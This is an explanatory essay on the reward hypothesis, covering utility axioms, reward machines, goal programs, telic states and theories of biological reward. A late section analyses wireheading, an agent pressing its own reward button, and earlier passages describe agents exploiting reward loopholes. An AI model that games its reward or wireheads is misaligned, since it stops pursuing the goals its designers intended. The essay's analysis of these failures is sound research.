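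A simple example shows why other rules break the axioms. If the robot always rushes, it scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, and if it always creeps, it scores 0 for speed and 10 for care. An owner who judges each policy by the lower of its two expected totals gives both a score of 0. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives expected totals of 5 and 5, so the coin toss scores 5. This breaks the independence axiom, which requires a coin toss between two equally good options to be exactly as good as either one.

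Bowling and colleagues make the same point about Miura, whose thresholds on several rewards can express more tasks than a single reward can, but only by violating at least one axiom. They also cite Pitis, Bailey and Ba, who proved in 2022 that some problems with several objectives cannot be reduced to one scalar.

Even a weighted sum may require a reward that depends on the date if the objectives have different discount factors. Suppose an owner discounts sales by 0.5 per month and reliability by 0.9, and adds the two. Plan A brings 3 more units of sales than plan B and 2 fewer units of reliability, so A is better by 1. If both plans start a month later, the advantage in sales shrinks to 1.5 and the disadvantage in reliability only to 1.8, so B is better. The delay has reversed the order, which breaks temporal γ-indifference, although each objective on its own is an ordinary discounted reward.

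An agent can still learn goals that a single Markov reward cannot express. Skalse and Abate list specialized algorithms for several of these goals. They also suggest that if a goal is a smooth function of the separate returns, an agent could improve its policy by following the gradient of that function.

### Safety first

Some designers would give one objective absolute priority over another. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) develop the mathematics of such goals by dropping the continuity axiom, building on a theorem Melvin Hausner published in 1954. If preferences satisfy the other three classical axioms, one can still compare lotteries by expected utility, but each utility may be a list of numbers instead of a single number. One compares the lists entry by entry, and a later entry matters only when all earlier ones are equal.

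Shakerinava and colleagues mainly consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Two numbers are then enough to rank lotteries. The first reflects the probability of staying safe, and the second reflects the expected utility of the safe outcomes. The agent maximizes the probability of safety and uses the second number only to break ties. They combine this with a version of memorylessness and obtain vector rewards that accumulate step by step, much as scalar rewards do.

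Such goals have an advantage over budgets. If discounting is strong enough, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. In a constrained MDP, the best policy may have to randomize, as with the sprinting robot, and may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues conclude that these convenient properties of MDPs don't rely on continuity.

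They acknowledge that absolute priority is appropriate only when objectives can't be traded off, which may not be common. Almost every action slightly changes the chance of an accident, so under absolute priority the second number would hardly ever matter, and the delivery robot might never leave the depot. People accept tiny risks of death for small conveniences, such as crossing the road for a coffee, which suggests that continuity describes their preferences fairly well.

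### Chance and choice

Many learning agents use a Boltzmann policy, which chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the agent's estimate of the expected return after taking a. The larger β is, the more often the agent takes the action it estimates to be best. Some of these agents also get a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread their choices.

The bonus conflicts with independence, which implies that a coin toss between two actions each worth 1 should also be worth 1. With β = 1, the bonus makes the toss worth 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, responds by applying independence only to lotteries that the environment imposes. He argues that when the agent itself chooses, having options can be worth more than a lottery with the same probabilities, because the agent could still change its mind.

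He then adds two kinds of axiom for choices. The first kind requires that better actions be more likely, and that improving an action never make the choice as a whole less valuable. The second kind, about irrelevant alternatives, requires that the relative probability of two actions depend only on the difference between their values, and that the probability of any action depend only on how much value the choice would lose without it. With at least three actions, these axioms lead to exactly the Boltzmann policy and the entropy bonus.

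Pitis grants that the condition about losing an action is a strong assumption and that much of the argument depends on it. He also describes a case where the treatment of alternatives fails. Suppose a language model has 11 equally good responses, 10 of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann policy chooses one of the paraphrases 91% of the time, although the 11 responses say only two different things.

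Pitis's interpretation of the bonus is harder to accept for an agent that already knows the exact value of every action, since the freedom to choose differently can't increase its expected return. It makes more sense for an agent that is still learning, or for a designer who values flexibility for its own sake, and Pitis treats it as a design decision. In either case, the bonus departs from Bowling and colleagues' idea of a goal, because their histories record what the agent did but not how likely it was to do it.

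### Vindication or a list of exclusions?

A supporter of the reward hypothesis can read the theorem as a vindication. One of the classical axioms rules out preferences that go in a circle. Someone with such preferences might pay a little to swap chocolate for a banana, the banana for an apple and the apple for chocolate again, and end up with the same chocolate and less money. If the other axioms are equally good tests of whether a goal makes sense, then every such goal has a reward that expresses it. Psychologists have found that people often violate the axioms, but Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from how people behave when they pursue it.

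A critic can read the same theorem as a list of what reward rules out: values that can't be compared, limits on averages and absolute priorities. Thoughtful people ask for all of these, and calling these goals irrational because they don't fit a formula would be circular.

The theorem can't settle this dispute, because it proves only that certain goals match certain rewards. Each axiom needs its own defense, and some are more convincing than others. Transitivity is very hard to reject. The example of the owner who changes her mind after the coin lands strongly supports independence, though fairness between applicants is an awkward case for it. Completeness is less convincing, because the judge can be undecided without being confused. Temporal γ-indifference is not a requirement of rationality, since someone can sensibly want cake once and then a walk.

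So the reward hypothesis, as a claim about what goals are, is most vulnerable where completeness and independence are in doubt. Engineers have more reason to worry about the fifth axiom, since most algorithms are designed for a reward that depends on the latest step. Skalse and Abate point out that the same problem affects methods that learn a reward from human data. Most of these methods fit a scalar Markov reward, so they will produce one even when no such reward can express the person's preferences.

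## Goals written as programs and logical descriptions

A reward function may be a poor way to describe a goal even when it can express that goal. Davidson and Gureckis make this argument both for goals that people specify for machines and for goals that "autotelic" agents set themselves in order to explore and learn. As Abel and Ho summarize the argument, two descriptions of the same goal can differ in how easily they combine with other goals, how well they generalize and how quickly an agent learns from them. A reward function alone has little of the structure that helps with these, because it supplies only a number for each step.

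*Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) mentions Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every spot of a grocery store's parking lot. A reward for this goal has to depend on which spots he has already used. A lot with only 20 spots has more than a million combinations of used and unused spots, and a table of rewards would have to cover them all. A short program that keeps a list of used spots works for a lot of any size.

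### Ninety-eight invented games

To study such goals, Davidson and colleagues built a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked people online to invent a scored single-player game to play there. They collected 98 games described in ordinary English and translated each by hand into a small programming language. Every program has a part that describes what the player must do and a part that computes the score. A program may also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends.

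In one participant's game, the player scores a point each time they throw a ball against a wall and then catch or touch it. The program for this game describes a sequence of conditions: the player holds the ball, the ball flies and touches the wall, and the player holds or touches it again. A computer can run the program on a recording of someone playing and count the completed sequences.

The programs show patterns in how people invent goals. The games contain 126 different structures, ignoring which objects are involved. The five most common account for 47.5% of all occurrences, and half of the 126 appear only once. So people reused a few common structures and also added many unusual ones. They also relied on common sense about objects. They mostly threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls.

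Davidson and colleagues then built a model that generates games. It gives each program a fitness score, which is a weighted sum of 89 features, such as the program's size, whether any condition is redundant, and whether recorded players had ever done what the game requires. Training adjusts the weights so that real games tend to score higher than damaged versions, which are made by randomly regenerating part of a real game's program.

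An evolutionary search then looks for programs with high fitness. It keeps an archive with one place for each combination of broad characteristics. At each step it alters a program from the archive, sometimes by mixing in parts of another, and keeps the result if its place is empty or holds a program with lower fitness. Of the 2,000 games the search produced, exactly half had higher fitness than the median human game. This shows that the search works, but it is weak evidence that the games are good, since the search was designed to raise fitness.

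The better test used 100 new participants, who rated games without knowing where they came from. Each saw three human games, three "matched" games (model games whose place in the archive also had a human game) and three "unmatched" ones. They rated seven qualities on five-point scales, which gave 892 usable evaluations. The table shows how much higher the human games scored on four of the qualities, after adjusting for differences between raters and between individual games:

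| Quality | Human minus matched | Human minus unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 |

None of the differences between human and matched games is statistically significant. Davidson and colleagues call the two kinds indistinguishable, which is a little strong, because the raters agreed with each other rather poorly and the margin of error on "human-like" allows for a gap of about 0.7 points. The unmatched games were clearly worse, except in creativity, where the difference could be due to chance. One unmatched game multiplies the points for dodgeballs in a bin by the number of credit cards or CDs in the same bin. Each part makes sense, but it is hard to see why anyone would combine them.

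The model has therefore learned what a typical human goal looks like, at least for goals set in one bedroom. Raters tended to find games with higher fitness more fun and more human-like, but less creative. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write an abstract goal such as "I want to do well in school" as a program. They suggest using a probability distribution over several programs to allow for different interpretations.

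### Fetch the coffee, then deliver it

Logicians and engineers have more compact languages for goals that unfold over time. Suppose a robot must fetch coffee and then deliver it to an office. Linear temporal logic adds operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so a designer can write the task as

eventually (coffee and eventually office)

where "coffee" is true when the robot reaches the coffee station and "office" is true when it reaches the office. If the robot must not break anything on the way, she can add "and always not broken". Every history makes the formula either true or false, and Subramani and colleagues score a policy by the probability that the formula comes out true. The score ignores speed. A delivery after three steps counts the same as one after three million, just as an undiscounted return in the corridor did not favor walking straight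 to the goal.

A reward machine describes the same task as a procedure for handing out rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give a version with two states:

| State of the machine | Robot reaches the coffee station | Robot reaches the office |
|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Reward 0; switch to "carrying coffee" | Reward 0; no change |
| Carrying coffee | Reward 0; no change | Reward 1; the task ends |

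Suppose the coffee station is on square A of the corridor, the office is on C, and the robot starts on B. If the state is only the robot's position, the reward is not Markov, because stepping from B to C earns 1 with coffee and 0 without it. A fixed rule based on position alone also can't make the robot go left from B first and right later. Including the machine's state in the state makes the reward Markov. With γ = 0.9, B then has a value of 0.81 without coffee, when the best move is left, and 1 with coffee, when the best move is right.

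This is the familiar remedy of adding memory, but Toro Icarte and colleagues also let the agent see the machine. Programmers normally hide the reward function's code from the agent, which has to discover by trial and error what earns a reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason to hide it, since somebody had to write the code anyway.

An agent that has access to the reward machine can also learn from what would have happened in a different situation. Suppose the robot moves from B to C without coffee. An ordinary learner finds out only that this move earned nothing. But the machine also determines what the same move would have earned with coffee, so the robot can update that estimate too. If estimates start at 0 and the step size is 0.5, its estimate for moving right from B with coffee rises to 0.5 before it has ever found the coffee station. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that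 Q-learning with these counterfactual updates still converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

In one experiment, a simulated running robot with six joints had to go back and forth between two points as often as it could in 1,000 steps. With counterfactual updates, it learned to complete nine laps on average. A standard algorithm that was given the state of the reward machine but did not exploit its structure still did no better than random after 30 million steps. So making the reward Markov was not enough to make the task learnable in practice.

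Another method breaks the task into stages, such as "get coffee" and "reach the office", and learns a separate skill for each. It often learned faster at first but then settled on a worse policy. The running robot, for example, learned to reach each point at full speed and overshot it, so it managed only about six laps. In the office, the agent goes to the nearest coffee station even if another is on a better route. But the staged method did best when the robot had to run to a single distant point, because the alternative method of imagining other states of the machine rarely revealed a reward in that task.

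All these methods assume that something detects when the robot has reached the coffee station. This is trivial on a grid, but for a real robot someone has to build the detector. If the robot can trigger it without getting any coffee, the reward machine will reward the wrong behavior.

According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a temporal formula specifies what should happen, and a reward machine specifies how to reward it. Subramani and colleagues prove that each language can express tasks that the other cannot, so the paper's ranking of reward machines as less expressive is too simple. The paper bases that ranking on the fact that reward machines cannot state conditions on an infinite sequence of events, such as a robot returning to its charger again and again forever, which no finite stretch of behavior can confirm or rule out. But a formula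 is only true or false of a history, whereas a reward machine can give different amounts of reward for different degrees of success.

*Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* proposes giving agents goals as combinations of simple finite-state machines, which anyone who can read a flow chart can understand. Plain English would be easier for most designers than programs or logical descriptions, but the paper objects that natural language is ambiguous. It also acknowledges that a subtle change to a finite-state machine can produce a very different task.

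### Form and meaning

In the parking lot example, a reward can express Wild's goal with enough memory, but writing it as a table is extremely laborious. The earlier example of the two rooms with red and blue buttons has a different problem, because no Markov reward over the given states ranks the policies as Alice wants. Abel and Ho's *The syntax and semantics of goals* provides terms for distinguishing these kinds of problems.

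In linguistics, syntax concerns the form of a sentence and semantics its meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. Abel and Ho treat rewards as the words of a goal language, and the rule that adds them up into values as its grammar. The meaning is the resulting preference over policies. One can then ask separately what a language can express and what its form is good for. Here is how they judge five of the languages in their survey:

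| Goal language | What its form makes easier | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Dynamic programming | The baseline |
| Full distribution of returns | Dynamic programming, generalization | Same as Markov reward |
| First-order logic | Dynamic programming, logical combination | Same as Markov reward |
| Temporal logic and reward machines | Dynamic programming, logical combination | More, including conditions on time |
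| Reward-producing programs | Varies | More, including conditions on time and composition |

So a new goal language can be useful even if it can't express anything new.

The distinction also explains when a designer can safely rewrite a reward. The corridor with a bonus of 0.25 for each step to the right had a loophole, because an agent could earn more by pacing between A and B than by reaching the goal. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to avoid this by assigning each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adding a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. If γ = 0.9, A has potential 0 and B has potential 0.25, stepping from A to B earns 0.225 and stepping back earns −0.25. Discounting the second step by γ makes the round trip worth 0.225 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0. If the goal has potential 0, the bonuses on the way there also cancel out, so the new reward gives the agent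 more guidance without changing the reward's meaning.

Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston Marathon in under four hours and aims each day to beat the previous day's time. If she counts only improvements, her best plan is to alternate between bad days and good ones, so she also has to count setbacks.

Combining goals requires similar care. In one situation, a rat might want a big piece of cheese and a small blue one to one side of its path. In another, it might want the big piece and a small pink one on the other side. Averaging the two routes would lead the rat straight to the big piece, and it would miss both small ones. To get all three pieces, one has to combine the goals first and then plan a route. Abel and Ho cite work by Geraud Nangue Tasse that allows this for some rewards, using the logical operations "and", "or" and "not".

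Two goals that sound alike may differ in meaning. Abel and Ho describe "eat out less" and "cook at home more" as semantically similar, and suggest that the second is easier to plan with because one can start by choosing a dish. But a person could eat out less by skipping dinner, without cooking more, and an agent good at finding loopholes would exploit that difference.

Abel and Ho leave open whether a theory of goals should start from form or meaning. They suspect that any account of goals that relates to experience will amount to a preference relation of some kind. If a goal's meaning is a ranking of policies, though, it depends on the environment, since the same reward can favor different behavior in two buildings. Most people would say a robot told to fetch coffee has the same goal in both. Bowling and colleagues' rankings of histories fit that intuition better.

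### States that come from the goal

In the approaches described so far, the designer describes the world first and then adds a goal. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, propose instead that an agent's goal determines which states it distinguishes in the first place. For example, a cold person judges objects by how well they produce heat, while a hungry person judges the same objects by whether they are edible.

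*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) starts from Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions of histories, which it calls experiences. Equally good distributions belong to the same "telic" state, from the Greek *telos*, meaning end or purpose. For example, if someone walking to a park cares only about getting there, all the routes that reach the park form a single state. If they also want coffee, that state splits into routes that pass their favorite café and routes that don't. The paper traces the idea to Dharmakīrti, a seventh-century Buddhist philosopher, who held that people group different things under one concept, such as "cup", because they serve the same purpose.

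To learn, the agent changes its policy so that its experiences are more likely to fall in a desirable telic state S. Amir and colleagues measure how far a policy π is from S by

R = min KL(P‖P_π), taken over all distributions P in S

where P_π is the distribution of experiences that π produces, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Suppose the walker wants at least half of her walks to pass the café, but her present habits take her past it only 20% of the time. The distance is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8), or about 0.22. The probability that N walks happen to include enough visits then shrinks roughly like e^(−0.22N). If she changes her habits so that 40% of her walks pass the café, the distance falls to 0.02. No reward appears anywhere in this calculation.

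Amir and colleagues applied the framework to data from rats that smelled an odor and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. One well gave a larger amount or gave it sooner, and the advantage changed from time to time. They assumed that each rat's goal was a weighted sum of three things, divided by the length of the experience: large rather than small amounts, short rather than long delays, and right rather than left pokes. They found the weights that best fitted each rat's behavior. The real rats put more weight on large amounts and short delays than simulated rats that chose at random. For one rat, they also showed that reaction times were related to its telic state but not consistently to how many trials it had completed.

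Rats unsurprisingly want more sugar sooner. A weighted sum divided by length is just an average reward, so the experiment doesn't test the goals that the theory is supposed to handle better. The claim that states come from goals also needs qualifying. The walker still has to know where she is and which streets lead to the café, but a telic state discards such details if they make no difference to how good an experience is. The 2025 paper assumes that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment, so much of the description of the world comes before the goal.

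A goal can also divide experience too coarsely to be useful for learning. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024) considers an agent whose desired telic state is too far from its present behavior to reach. It proposes refining the goal to create intermediate states that the agent can reach through small changes to its policy.

There is better evidence for the milder claim that goals affect how people and animals represent the world. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews an experiment in which people in a brain scanner imagined using various objects to anchor a boat or start a fire. Activity in several areas of the cortex reflected how useful an object was for the current goal, as well as which object it was. But the brain may also represent the objects in other ways, since people can switch from anchoring a boat to starting a fire without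 having to learn again what a rock is.

### Where people's goals come from

If goals shape what an agent notices, a theory of learning also has to explain how the agent selects them. Experimenters usually avoid the question by telling participants what to do. Molinaro and Collins argue that choosing a goal is much like any other choice based on value. People weigh a goal's expected benefits against its drawbacks, and they tend to return to tasks at which they have succeeded. They also copy goals from others, which saves them from working out each goal's value themselves.

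Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that the theory is somewhat circular, because goals help determine what a person finds rewarding and past rewards help determine which goals she chooses. They think this may be a strength, since the circularity could explain habits and addiction. But some values must come from elsewhere to start the process, and Molinaro and Collins point to innate needs such as food and water.

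People may also choose goals that will teach them something. Researchers usually measure learning progress by changes in performance, but someone can be close to mastering a task while still failing at it. *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people can estimate this hidden progress from what they know about their actions and the environment. *Modeling goal selection with program synthesis* (Byers, Zhao and Niv, 2024) addresses the difficulty of choosing among a vast number of possible goals. Its model narrows the search to goals a person might consider by generating short programs, each specifying a set of states and a reward function.

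### Is it still reward?

Most of these languages are better ways to write down a reward. Davidson and colleagues call the score their programs produce a "reward", and a reward machine outputs rewards by design. Temporal logic also gives each history a number, 1 if the formula is true and 0 if false, and ranks policies by the average, though it looks more like an alternative to reward. However, discounting can prevent an ordinary reward from capturing conditions on an infinite future.

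If a goal assigns each history a number and averages those numbers, it satisfies the four classical axioms of utility theory, whatever language the designer writes it in. So a more expressive program won't help the judge who finds neither of two sentences better, or Alice, who wants applicants from both regions to get the same form.

Amir and colleagues' definition of a goal can accommodate Alice's, because it ranks whole distributions. "Both regions get the same form" is a property of a distribution, so the policies she accepts could make up one telic state. Ranking distributions departs from using reward, but dynamic programming may not work with it. Dynamic programming splits a return into the next reward and the value of what follows, and a preference over whole distributions cannot always be split that way.

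People may use both a rich description of a goal and a reward. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) suggests that people learn efficiently by compressing complex information about a goal into a stable reward function. Participants who processed rewards faster also tended to learn better, perhaps because judging their own success took less effort. Similarly, the designer of a reward machine describes the task in terms of events, and the machine converts her description into numbers. She can also check the description before training starts. The reward machine for the coffee task has only two short rows, so she has a fair chance of noticing that the robot will earn its reward even if the cup is empty when it arrives.

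## What reward corresponds to in humans and animals

The designer of a reward machine chooses its numerical rewards, but nobody chooses them for a mouse. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) calls this the "reward paradox". The world doesn't award points for good behavior as a video game does, and animals have no obvious channel for receiving them. They taste apples and feel warmth, and their brains have to work out how valuable these sensations are.

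The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues in his Amherst symposium talk, *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), that biological reward signals are evidence about what an animal is ultimately after, roughly as signals from the eye are evidence about how far away things are.

### A sound, then cheese

His example is a mouse that hears a sound and then gets a piece of cheese, which has a reward of 1. The mouse learns by the rule from the corridor, which researchers call temporal-difference learning. To keep the numbers simple, de Font-Reaulx leaves out discounting and uses a step size of 1, so each estimate changes by the whole prediction error:

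δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

Here s is the sound and s′ is the moment when the cheese arrives. If all values start at 0, the first piece of cheese produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the sound rises to 1. The next time, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because the mouse already expected the cheese. If the sound then comes without cheese, the error is −1 and the value falls back to 0.

Temporal-difference learning is named for the difference between predictions made at successive times. Haas explains it with Sutton's example of weather forecasts. Suppose Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and Tuesday's gives 60%. Temporal-difference learning lowers Monday's prediction on Tuesday, without waiting to see whether it rains on Saturday.

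In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the activity of dopamine neurons closely follows this prediction error. Their finding is a major reason to think that brains do something like temporal-difference learning. But the error depends on r, and we can know that a brain computes the error without knowing what r stands for.

De Font-Reaulx thinks the reward r has to meet two demands that are hard to satisfy together. It must be simple enough for an innate signal to supply, since a newborn mouse needs something to learn from. It must also be what the animal ultimately tries to achieve, because an ideal reinforcement learning agent maximizes its expected sum of r. A burst of brain activity meets the first demand, but it seems unlikely to be what a person ultimately tries to achieve.

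### Innate signals or acquired goals

Nativism, in de Font-Reaulx's terminology, is the view that rewards are the signals that stimuli such as calorie-rich food, sex and bodily harm trigger innately. Other things, like a sound or a $20 bill, become valuable by predicting these stimuli. Many neuroscientists take this view for granted, and it fits well with temporal-difference learning.

De Font-Reaulx raises two objections to nativism. The first is that it reduces science and love to means of triggering innate signals, a familiar complaint against the theory that people only ever pursue pleasure. The second concerns wireheading, which means acting to raise the reward signal itself instead of achieving what the signal was meant to track. If the signal were the goal, the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces it. Yet people regard compulsive doomscrolling as a problem,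 and on reflection they can resist it.

A nativist can reply to both objections. The list of innate rewards may be longer than food and sex. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, think evolution probably made exploration and play enjoyable in themselves, so a scientist's curiosity need not be a means to anything else. And the button is a problem only for nativists who also think that animals aim at the signal. A nativist could instead hold that the signal trains the animal, which then pursues whatever it has learned to value, as in Byrnes's example of people who refuse an addictive drug. But this view gives up the second demand, and it leaves unclear what learned values are estimates of, and so what an animal gets wrong when it chooses badly.

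The goal-based view identifies reward with achieving the things a person wants for their own sake, such as proving a famous conjecture or seeing her children flourish. Juechems and Summerfield give the most detailed version. They start from the body's setpoints, the levels of food, water and warmth that an animal tries to maintain, and define reward as how much closer the animal gets to them.

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its straight-line distance from the setpoint is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A unit of water reduces this to 4.24, a reward of 0.76, while a unit of food would give a reward of only 0.53. Further units of water give rewards of 0.64, 0.44 and 0.16. The model therefore explains why the same drink is worth less to an animal that has already drunk, and nobody has to write this effect into a reward function.

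Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn setpoints for things like money, health and moral worth. A high school student can't compare every possible future, so she decides to become a lawyer and then chooses actions that bring her closer to that goal, such as studying for exams instead of seeing friends. Taxi drivers similarly tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on days when customers are plentiful.

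Evidence from the brain is more limited. In one experiment, people collected lions and elephants for a virtual zoo, and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex reflected how far each choice evened up the two numbers. But the experimenters paid people according to the lower number, so evening them up also earned more money. Juechems and Summerfield call the evidence preliminary and accept that setpoints don't explain everything, since hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value.

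De Font-Reaulx mainly objects that this theory leads to a regress. People acquire new goals, presumably by learning, but the theory says learning needs a goal to measure progress against. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge much the same circularity. Juechems and Summerfield raise it too, and admit that they don't know how people set goals. Tracing every goal back to innate needs would stop the regress, but it would also make becoming a lawyer only an indirect way to get food and warmth, which was the complaint against nativism.

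De Font-Reaulx adds that one theory of reward is unlikely to fit both proving a conjecture and eating calories, because they play such different roles in the mind.

### Reward as evidence

His own proposal, evidentialism, assigns the two demands to different things. The signal is innate and simple, and its job is to update what the animal has learned. What the animal aims at is a hidden quantity that he calls basic value. (This is not value in the sense of the value function, which estimates how much basic value the future will bring.)

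The brain uses reward much as it uses signals from the eye. Light from an object produces a signal in the retina, which the brain uses to represent how far away the object is. The representation is about the distance, not the retina. In the same way, cheese produces a reward signal, which the mouse uses to represent how good cheese is.

If this is right, a person's ultimate aim never changes, only her estimates of what serves it, so she can acquire new goals without a regress. She can also revise those estimates by reasoning. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories, and then wants it less, although she has received no new reward signal.

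Philosophers have defended a similar view of desire, which McCormack (2023) calls "perceptualism". On this view, to desire something is to represent it as good in some respect, much as perception represents things. The blog post *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* applies the idea to reward. Someone who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae, and enjoys them has received evidence that escamoles are good, and so has learned something about her own values. One could object that she has learned only what escamoles taste like. The difference matters when tastes change. When a teenager stops liking a band, it seems more natural to say that her values changed than that she discovered what she had valued all along. Evidentialism doesn't allow her deepest values to change.

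De Font-Reaulx makes the proposal precise by modifying the MDP. In place of the reward there is a function u_θ(s, a, s′), the basic value of moving from s to s′ by action a. It depends on a parameter θ that the agent never observes. After each step the agent receives an observation o, which is the reward signal, with a probability that depends on the step and on θ. It keeps a belief b(θ), the probability it gives to each possible θ, and updates this by Bayes' rule:

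new b(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × b(θ)

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. To estimate a value, the agent averages over the possible θ, weighted by its belief.

Suppose a mouse finds an unfamiliar kind of berry that is either good (basic value 1) or worthless (basic value 0), and at first it considers both equally likely. Good berries taste pleasant 80% of the time and worthless ones 30% of the time. After one pleasant taste, the probability that the berries are good is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15), or about 0.73, and after two it is about 0.88. Since the basic value is either 1 or 0, these probabilities are also the mouse's estimates of a berry's basic value. If its assumptions about taste are correct and the evidence isn't systematically misleading, its belief will settle on the truth.

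A mouse doesn't have to calculate any of this. De Font-Reaulx points out that ordinary temporal-difference learning, with o in place of r, also arrives at the right values if

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

where θ* is the true parameter. In words, the signal may be wrong on any occasion but must be right on average. Cheese worth 1 might produce signals of 0.6, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.1. With the step size of 1 from the earlier example, the mouse's estimate would jump to each new signal in turn, but if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimate settles at 1. The result assumes that the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state and visits them all often enough.

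### When the signal is sugar

De Font-Reaulx also names a case where learning fails. Suppose the hidden target is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. With some invented numbers, a temporal-difference learner would end up like this:

| Food | Basic value | Average signal | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lentil soup | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

It will choose donuts forever. More experience makes its estimates more precise without making them any more accurate.

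Bayes' rule doesn't help if the agent misunderstands its own signals. An agent that shares the mouse's assumptions about taste and starts at even odds will be 99% sure that donuts are good for it after eating five pleasant ones. If it knew that sugary food is just as likely to taste pleasant when it's unhealthy as when it's healthy, its belief would stay at 50%. The number on the label could then determine whether it judges donuts to be good for it.

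But the agent has to learn somehow that the reward signal from sugar is misleading. The hypothesis that sugar is good and the signal is accurate predicts the same signals as the hypothesis that healthy food is good and the signal is biased toward sugar, so no number of meals can change their relative probability. The agent needs another kind of evidence, and some prior idea of how that evidence bears on basic value. Reading "600 calories" makes someone want a donut less only if she already thinks that so many calories are bad. That belief might come from other reward signals, such as feeling sick after a large meal, or from something innate. The evidentialist therefore has to assume more innate structure than a single simple signal.

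### A target that may not exist

De Font-Reaulx argues that this is still reinforcement learning, because a standard MDP is the special case in which the signal always equals basic value. He also cites earlier AI work with a similar structure, including a 2016 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a robot tries to maximize a person's reward without knowing what that reward is. This seems right mathematically. But Sutton's hypothesis is about maximizing the sum of a *received* signal, and an evidentialist agent maximizes something it never receives. If de Font-Reaulx is correct, the hypothesis is wrong about the goals of the animals that inspired the field.

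De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. He denies that the theory requires goodness to exist as a feature of the world, as distance does. In his example, a man called Kurt optimizes for holiness, and we can explain everything Kurt does by his beliefs about what is holy, even if nothing is. The post *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* similarly compares human values to a fictional character. People can learn about their values and hold beliefs about them, and reward signals are like the screen on which they see the character.

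This is enough to explain behavior, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. A signal can be misleading only if there is a fact it misrepresents. The condition for learning compares the signal with the true θ*, and sugar counts as a bias only because healthy eating was stipulated to be the target. If nothing in the world or in Kurt determines the true θ*, his signals are neither accurate nor biased. An author's text settles many of the facts about a fictional character, but it isn't clear what settles the facts about a person's values. De Font-Reaulx can still say that Kurt *regards* some signals as misleading, which may be all that psychology needs, but this doesn't show that Kurt is right to regard them that way.

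### Would such an agent press the button?

De Font-Reaulx thinks evidentialism has a useful consequence for AI safety, which is that a rational agent that treats reward as evidence would not wirehead. Pressing its reward button would only give it misleading evidence about its target. He compares this to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know how it works.

The Bayesian calculation supports him if the agent understands the button. The button produces a strong signal whether or not anything good has happened, so the signal doesn't change the agent's belief, and the agent has no reason to press it. But an agent that mistakes the button for a source of something good is like the one eating donuts. Each press makes it more confident, and it will press as eagerly as an agent that wanted the signal for its own sake.

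A temporal-difference learner has no protection against wireheading, because its update rule uses the reward signal but no information about where the signal came from. If the button produces a signal of 10, the learned value of pressing it rises to 10. The convergence result doesn't apply, since the button's signal is badly biased. To resist the button, an agent needs a fairly accurate model of its own reward signals. De Font-Reaulx's claims that simple learning is enough and that the agent won't wirehead are therefore true of different agents.

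Real animals seem to fall somewhere in between. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain areas of their brains. People keep scrolling on their phones when they know it does them no good, but they also sometimes stop. An evidentialist could attribute the scrolling to simple learning and the stopping to reflection, though a nativist with a theory of learned values can give much the same explanation.

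### What evolution rewards

If reward signals are evidence, something has to keep them reasonably accurate. De Font-Reaulx's dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, suggests that evolution has plausibly tuned our minds to interpret these signals in ways that steer us toward what is good for us. Singh and colleagues had already simulated how selection might shape reward. They define the best reward function for a learner as the one that gives the learner the highest average fitness across the environments it might be born into. Fitness is measured over the learner's whole life, and the learner never observes it.

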